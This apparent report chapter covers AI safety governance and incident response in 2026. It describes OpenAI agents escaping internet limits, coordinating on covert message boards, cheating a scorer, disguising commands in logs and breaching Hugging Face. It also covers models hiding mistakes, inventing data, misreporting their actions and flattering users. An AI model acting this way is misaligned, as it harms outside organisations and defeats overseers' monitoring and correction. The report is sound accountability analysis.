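OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Staff first test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for better safeguards.

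The group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and may decide without it. A board committee can review the leaders' decision, and the board can reverse it if necessary. By contrast, a nuclear plant's operator needs permission from a regulator that doesn't profit from the electricity.

Another objection is that OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk without defining "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state a level of assurance. This is largely right, since the text doesn't settle whether a one-in-100 or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from a failed safeguard would be acceptable. The commentary also praises the 2025 version's attention to misalignment in models that OpenAI uses internally,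 which the older version barely covered.

For misalignment, the framework lists five possible arguments that a model is safe:

- it can't carry out the harmful task on its own;
- it reliably acts on human values, even in new situations;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people or other systems would catch a harmful action in time;
- it lacks the access it would need to do the harm.

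One argument may be enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm. The last two would also protect people from many ordinary mistakes. The argument that a model follows instructions helps less, because the instructions may be wrong.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, though it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. It also sorts loss of control into three tiers. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can escape supervision without being reliably detected. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

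### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. Version 3 of its policy dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It also separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

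Anthropic's main reason was competition. If careful developers stopped and the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found the science less decisive than it had hoped, because tests often could neither rule out a danger from a model nor provide clear evidence of one. Finally, governments had not introduced the rules that Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage, and it thought one company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone.

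Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he worried that losing fixed tripwires could let danger increase gradually without ever prompting anyone to stop. The new condition may also seldom apply, because companies disagree about who is ahead and a leader that pauses starts to lose its lead. If every developer adopted the same rule, it could require at most one of them to pause at any time.

Anthropic's argument is strongest when a rival would soon cause the same catastrophe anyway. It is much weaker when the danger is a developer's own errors, for the same reason that the argument from marginal risk is. A pause at OpenAI would have prevented its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, whatever its rivals were doing. But if a company would break a promise under pressure, the promise gives the public false confidence, and a candid risk report may be worth more.

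Companies can still pause without having promised to. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news article from РБК-Україна, reports that OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, somewhat weakening its competitive position. The article is about a proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November, which asked leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. Developers would first have to show that they could monitor a model's behaviour well enough. Shared thresholds would reduce the commercial disadvantage of caution, which was Anthropic's main concern, but only if rivals joined and somebody checked their evidence.

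### A safety case for one hospital ward

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems do not pose unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, where a failure could kill people or seriously damage property, and notes that a failure of advanced AI could do the same in some uses.

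Suppose a hospital wants to use the medication agent on one ward for three months, during which it will write 9,000 orders.

**Claim.** The chance that the agent causes a patient's death on this ward in these three months is no more than one in 1,000.

The argument is that the agent can cause a death only if it writes a dangerous order, the order passes a fixed dose limit in the hospital's software, a pharmacist approves it, and nobody notices the patient's symptoms or blood tests in time.

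**Evidence.** The figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes a dangerous order | 9 in a replay of 9,000 past orders | 9 in three months |
| Dose limit lets it through | 100 of 300 planted errors | 1 in 3 |
| Pharmacist approves it | 6 of 300 planted errors in a drill | 1 in 50 |
| Staff fail to save the patient | 2 of 120 past overdoses | 1 in 60 |

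Multiplying the estimates gives 9 × 1/3 × 1/50 × 1/60 = 0.001 expected deaths, which just meets the claim.

The weakest estimate is the pharmacists' approval rate for dangerous orders, because they knew they were in a drill and may have read the orders more closely than they would on a busy afternoon. If they approve half of the dangerous orders in real work, the expected number of deaths rises to 0.025, or about one in 40. The estimate of how often an overdose kills is also shaky, because two deaths among 120 overdoses is compatible with a true rate of about one in 20. Multiplying the estimates also assumes that an order that gets past one check is no harder for the next to catch, which may be false for a patient with a rare kidney disease.

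The hospital could repeat the drill without warning, or have the software hold every unusual dose until a second pharmacist checks it. The safety case should also expire if the developer changes the model or the hospital gives the agent more permissions.

Safety cases can fail when the people writing them look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the crucial dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years, and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

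### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most release policies apply once a model exists, but some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should complete structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, the training that adjusts a model to earn higher scores on tasks. Ideally these would be full safety cases covering the model's alignment, its isolation and the monitoring of its behaviour.

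*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the review that would follow. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected training run.

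The dissent report addresses the weakness that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case, if its author has enough time and independence to find real faults. The veto is also stronger than any power the Safety Advisory Group has under the 2025 framework. But everyone who holds the veto works for OpenAI, and the proposal covers only this kind of training. As The Indian Express points out, the proposal doesn't apply to using a model inside the company or releasing it to the public.

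OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability. Aircraft engineers can often reuse evidence from an earlier design because the new aircraft has familiar parts and flies in familiar conditions, but a more capable AI model may be able to get around the safeguard that the previous safety case relied on. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to make these practices standard.

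### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update had no obvious bearing on weapons, hacking or AI research, the areas covered by the revised Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published ten days earlier. After the update, the model began to flatter people. OpenAI later said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

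In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained its decision to release a model update that turned out to flatter users. The update combined several changes that had looked useful separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

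OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite a vague warning from experienced people. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval as evidence that the training had worked. A person who enjoys flattery will give it a thumbs-up in both cases, so the trial was likely to miss the fault that the training had encouraged. The testers' unease didn't depend on users' approval, so it deserved weight despite being vague. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when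 the evidence was a matter of judgement and other measurements looked good. It also planned tests for flattery.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users which actions it had or hadn't taken, and more inclined to go ahead with a task without asking permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

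Both tendencies could turn a small error into a large one. If the medication agent changes an order without permission and then reports that it didn't, the pharmacist has no reason to check the order. A capability threshold might miss this problem, since the new model could be more dangerous than the old one without being more capable. OpenAI instead compared the two models' behaviour, much as programmers do in regression testing.

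If developers only compare a model with its predecessor, a model that is just as deceptive would pass, and so would a series of models that each became worse by too little to measure. Developers also need a fixed standard, such as a maximum rate of false reports about an agent's own actions.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and for being open about it. The decision suggests that OpenAI gave more weight to warnings from internal testing than it had in April 2025. But the circumstances made cancelling easier, because OpenAI had just paused work on its most capable models after another agent got past its internet restrictions, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal product decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model like the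 flattering GPT-4o, which users liked and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release.

OpenAI hopes to take GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version from before this later training, and train it again with reinforcement learning. If the deception came from the cancelled version's later training, a new attempt may avoid it. The company will still need to test the new model in unfamiliar settings, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model can pass the usual tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its original training.

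## Responding to errors after they happen

OpenAI discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before the model's public release, so cancelling it was enough. Two months earlier, another company had announced the damage from an OpenAI error before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Once an error has done harm, the developer has to detect and contain it, notify the people affected, investigate the cause, correct the error and publish an account. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this work, called incident response, from incident reporting and information sharing between companies. It suggests that AI developers learn from aviation and nuclear energy, which have had to organise all three.

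### The six steps

Suppose the medication agent begins restarting blood thinners too soon after operations. The table compares the response to this error with the response to the dental clinic's lost bookings.

| Step | Lost bookings | Blood thinners restarted too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A patient arrives and has no appointment | Doctors may take the bleeding for an ordinary complication |
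| Contain | Restore the previous version | Stop every copy of the model, and any model trained on its answers |
| Notify | Clinics and their patients | Hospitals, patients, and anyone else whose systems the agent changed |
| Investigate | Reproduce the failure and find the faulty line | Rerun many similar cases and search the training data and the agent's records |
| Correct | Patch the line and add a regression test | Remove a permission now, retrain later, and test in unfamiliar settings |
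| Publish | Name the cause | Give the likely causes and revise them as evidence comes in |

People usually have to contain an error before they understand its cause. The hospital should take away the agent's power to restart drugs as soon as it suspects a pattern, even if the first few cases might be coincidence. It also has to save the agent's records before shutting the agent down, because they may be the only evidence of what the agent did and in what order.

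After a model makes an error, investigators can put it back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they couldn't do with a person. They can also read its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. But these notes can be misleading, and an agent with enough access can alter its own records.

Correcting an error often takes two steps, one much slower than the other. Engineers can close a security hole within hours, but if the model has also learned to look for such holes, it will keep doing so until somebody retrains it. OpenAI found in July 2026 that closing a hole can gain developers little time.

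### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. This happened during an internal OpenAI test of how well the models could attack computers. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a practice program to break into and a hidden code to bring back as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with its safeguards on, played a smaller part.

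The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
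| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and staff begin to repair it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two cases and tells Hugging Face |
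| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had contained the intrusion and told law enforcement before its announcement, but did not know whose agent was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its response, which suggested both companies were investigating the same attack.

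OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The team that saw the message board in late May had the most important information, but the leaders handling the server crash on 5 July didn't know the board existed or understand what it meant. They treated the crash as a security problem with one server. AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it failed to connect reports from different hospitals.

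### How many agents took part and what they reached

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how many agents were involved. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in tests that began on 8 July, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

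The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also changed the code in one private collection, but the change never reached the live service. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of computers in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

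### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of behaviour: cheating to raise a score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

The test encouraged the second pattern. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw an agent had to use could not produce the required result. An agent that could stop and report that a task was impossible would have had less reason to look elsewhere, but the agents rarely gave up.

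Training had strengthened the other habits. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly probed the test equipment for ways to cheat, and that training had rewarded this. Unauthorised communication had also become more common during the run. OpenAI believes agents learned it from other exercises in which they were supposed to work together.

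The messages then affected how individual agents behaved. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A safeguard that relies on each agent's judgement is weaker if another agent can talk it out of a correct decision.

OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the break-in, while METR concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The two accounts are compatible. Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised these agents' scores. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the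 answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### A repair that lasted two days

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research jobs, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the server. This also erased the message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and built another message board.

OpenAI needed to treat the agents' behaviour as part of the fault. In the first repair, staff closed the hole they had found, which would have been reasonable for ordinary software. But the prototype had been in training while the first message board and internet access existed, and erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned.

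*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a number of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models had both contributed. The experts have a strong case, since a server with no route to the internet would have contained the agents regardless of what they had learned. But the failed repair also supports Chen's view, because a company that closes security holes one at a time needs to know how quickly its models will find the next one.

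OpenAI's second response was much broader. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and blocked the test. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which staff had found only after the main shutdown. A company needs an accurate list of its models to be sure it has stopped them all.

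OpenAI then strengthened isolation and monitoring, two of its four layers of protection. It is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart. Under these rules, a sighting like the one in late May should reach people who can stop a test. OpenAI also plans to set levels of bad behaviour at which it will intervene during training, instead of waiting for the next model.

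### What outsiders could check

METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised commands as other commands. All the cases it saw were small, but investigators of future incidents may have to check the records against a source that the agents couldn't access.

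OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove information that was not already public, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR did not examine OpenAI's response or whether its repairs would work. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that while drafting the report it kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience discouraged them.

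These conditions are better than no outside investigation, and OpenAI shared a lot of material. But they are much weaker than those in aviation, where government investigators have a legal right to evidence and don't need the airline's permission to publish. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and trace the most serious ones to their origins in training. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review this work.

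Early accounts of an incident are often wrong in places. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and clarified that Astra was not involved. It argues that such changes are not failures as long as the company dates and explains them. A company that waits for a perfect account delays warning other possible victims.

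### Anthropic's breaches and the wiki

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency, in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026), reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and that the incidents dated back to April. A harmful software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

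Engineers can correct a wrong setting and check that it stays corrected, but the correction won't show whether a model would recognise that it had left the test and stop. The announcement came up to four months after the first of these incidents, whereas OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended.

In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had written to outside websites but did not tell the public. One of the sites was DSEwiki, an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident and promised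 disclosure rules for future cases.

The posts don't appear to have seriously harmed anyone, which may be why the company saw no need to announce them. But unauthorised communication between agents also helped cause the Hugging Face breach. A harmless incident can therefore be a useful warning to other developers, as near misses are in aviation.

### The training pauses of 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their safeguards were sufficient, they stopped some of their work.

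| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |

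OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. It then paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026).

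"OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites" (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

The September response was much broader than the July one and came much earlier. In late June, staff had let a single test continue after an alert. In September, the company stopped work on a whole group of models because one agent had sent questions to a chatbot, although this had caused far less damage than the July attack. The company may have learned to treat a small escape as evidence about its safeguards. But it was also under much more public scrutiny than in June, so this one case can't show whether it would act as quickly without that scrutiny.

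A pause keeps the models from causing new incidents while staff work on the safeguards, but its length doesn't show whether the repair succeeded. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI changed in those 11 days and which tests the new safeguards had to pass before work resumed.

### OpenAI's disclosure process

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework from OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, has a section on detecting and investigating such incidents and reporting them to authorities. The existing routines did not easily cover the breach at Hugging Face or the wiki posts, and in September OpenAI added a separate process for telling the public about misalignment.

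OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate and place it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
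| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving other organisations | None |

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that a case can qualify for public disclosure even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern. OpenAI may publish a case before it has fixed the behaviour. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders, although Fried and Sabin mention no way to appeal outside the company.

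OpenAI's reporting process has no deadline for the worst cases. The company says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Some delay is reasonable because publishing details of a security hole before the victim has closed it could help other attackers. But OpenAI could still commit to issuing a short first notice within a fixed time. It has said only that it may issue one, even though it did so within a day of linking its agents to the breach.

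### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. All concerned training runs or unreleased models:

- A model from the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, including instructions to ignore its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data. It often followed the notes about hiding mistakes.
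- A model looking for earnings figures found and used somebody else's exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public websites so that they could cite them or search for a matching image.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged answers through an internal server.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to the internet to share it, after being told to use only local files.

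None of these six did damage on the scale of the July breach, but several involved the same habits. The second report is especially relevant to the medication agent. If it writes "don't mention the missed dose" in its notes at midnight, it may follow that instruction at 6 a.m., when a nurse asks what happened overnight. Staff who read only its answers would not learn about the mistake.

OpenAI acknowledges that the reports cannot show how common such behaviour is. Estimating that would require knowing how many tasks the company examined and how it searched them. Six reports would be alarming if OpenAI had examined 600 tasks, but might reflect a very thorough search if it had examined 600 million. OpenAI also chooses which cases to report, and it has an interest in how the public sees its models.

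Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for several of the cases, 114 days before publication. Two of the uploads had happened in October 2025 and January 2026, so OpenAI took months to find them and then months to report them. It had previously collected cases and published them together. If it meets its new targets, it will publish a simple case about eight days after it starts counting, but it may still be slow to find the case in the first place.

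Critics had reason to complain about the timing, since Hugging Face announced the July attack and outside researchers revealed the wiki posts before OpenAI did. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. After the wiki story, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The new process is voluntary, so the public still depends on OpenAI to find incidents, classify them correctly and publish them.

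### Legal duties to report

Some incidents must also go to the authorities. The three main sets of rules for developers of the most capable models have different deadlines.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
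| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new state office for AI | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and national authorities | Voluntary way to meet duties that have applied since August 2025 |

The EU's Code has the most detailed reporting schedule. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report can be short, with more to follow as the investigation continues. The AI Act, which is binding, requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

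California's 15-day deadline depends on when the company discovered the incident, which can be hard to determine. If OpenAI's 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, they would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. If they started on 20 July, when staff connected the two cases, the deadline would have been 4 August. A company that takes longer to understand an incident can therefore get a later deadline.

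The breach may not have triggered the California duty. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, under the legal definition discussed earlier. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. A regulator could argue that the fourth applied, because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the risk was not catastrophic.

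The five-day European deadline fits a cyberattack better. If OpenAI learned of the attack on 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July, assuming the Code covers this use of a prototype in internal testing. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that European reports go to officials, not the public, and that the wiki posts fit none of the Code's categories cleanly. Incidents that reveal a dangerous tendency but cause no serious harm are therefore handled mostly through voluntary processes like OpenAI's.

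Authorities may investigate an incident even if nobody had to report it. The Next Web notes that California's attorney general is reportedly looking into the Hugging Face breach, and that 15 states have demanded that the evidence be preserved.

### When a victim can claim compensation

In the EU, a person harmed by a faulty product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this rule explicitly to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones.

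The directive calls a product defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. So if the medication agent orders ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer doesn't have to find the faulty line of code or the training example that caused it. The court considers the product's purpose, its foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it serves, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale.

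Suppose a hospital buys the agent in 2027. It works well until the developer retrains it in 2028, and the new version harms a patient. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on the market. The new rules remove this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control, so a developer remains responsible for the changes it makes to a model after release.

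An update can also be so large that the law treats the result as a new product. If the hospital retrained the agent that heavily, outside the developer's control, the hospital could become liable as a manufacturer. Under the directive, a court can't call the 2027 version defective merely because the 2028 version is safer.

The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. This could become the main dispute for a trained model. The developer may say that no existing test would have revealed the failure, and the patient may answer that the developer knew such models fail unpredictably and sold one anyway. The directive's introductory text supports the patient, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour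 should remain liable for the harm.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules matter for AI because the developer holds the weights, the training data and usually the records.

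The directive leaves out some serious losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Jason Lemkin, whose business database an agent deleted, would have had no claim under it, and neither would savers who lost money through biased advice. The directive also does not treat information itself as a product, so the hikers' families might have to persuade a court that the invented path came from defective software.

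Hugging Face could not rely on the directive either, since it is a company and OpenAI had not put the prototype on the market. It would need to bring another kind of claim, such as one for negligence. The possibility of such claims gives developers a reason to prevent errors, but also to be careful about what they publish afterwards, because the other side's lawyers can use a frank account of missed warnings. Aviation law restricts the use of official accident findings in court, which partly solves this problem. AI developers who publish voluntary incident reports have no comparable protection.

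## How well developers manage these risks

Outsiders can rarely watch AI developers at work, so most systematic evidence about their safety practices comes from what the companies publish. Researchers have scored the companies' policies and graded their wider record, and journalists have reported how many incidents the companies are examining. These figures help readers compare companies, but none gives the probability of a catastrophic error.

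### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), written at the non-profit SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper's figures differ between versions, and those used here come from the latest, which dates from February 2026 or later.

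The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether it states how much risk the company will accept. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the criterion, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores more than a phrase such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, and more important criteria carry more weight within each area. The four areas count equally, so Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

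| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best attainable by copying other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating them with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a hypothetical company would get if, for each criterion, it copied the best passage written by any of the twelve companies. That score is three times the overall median.

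The gap is widest in governance, where developers could copy other industries. Banks, for example, have long had a senior executive responsible for risk. The AI developers' median score for having one was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best passages would score only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This is partly a scientific problem, since a company can't easily promise to limit how often a rare error happens if it can't estimate that frequency.

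No company scored above 10% for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed, which is the most worrying result for catastrophic errors. Most of the frameworks cover only two to four familiar areas, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

These scores are based on what companies publish rather than what they do, so a careless company will score well if it publishes detailed promises, and a careful one that publishes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits), although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. The scores also depend only on whether a framework describes a process, not on whether the process is any good, so a promise of outside audits earns marks even if the auditors turn out to be incompetent.

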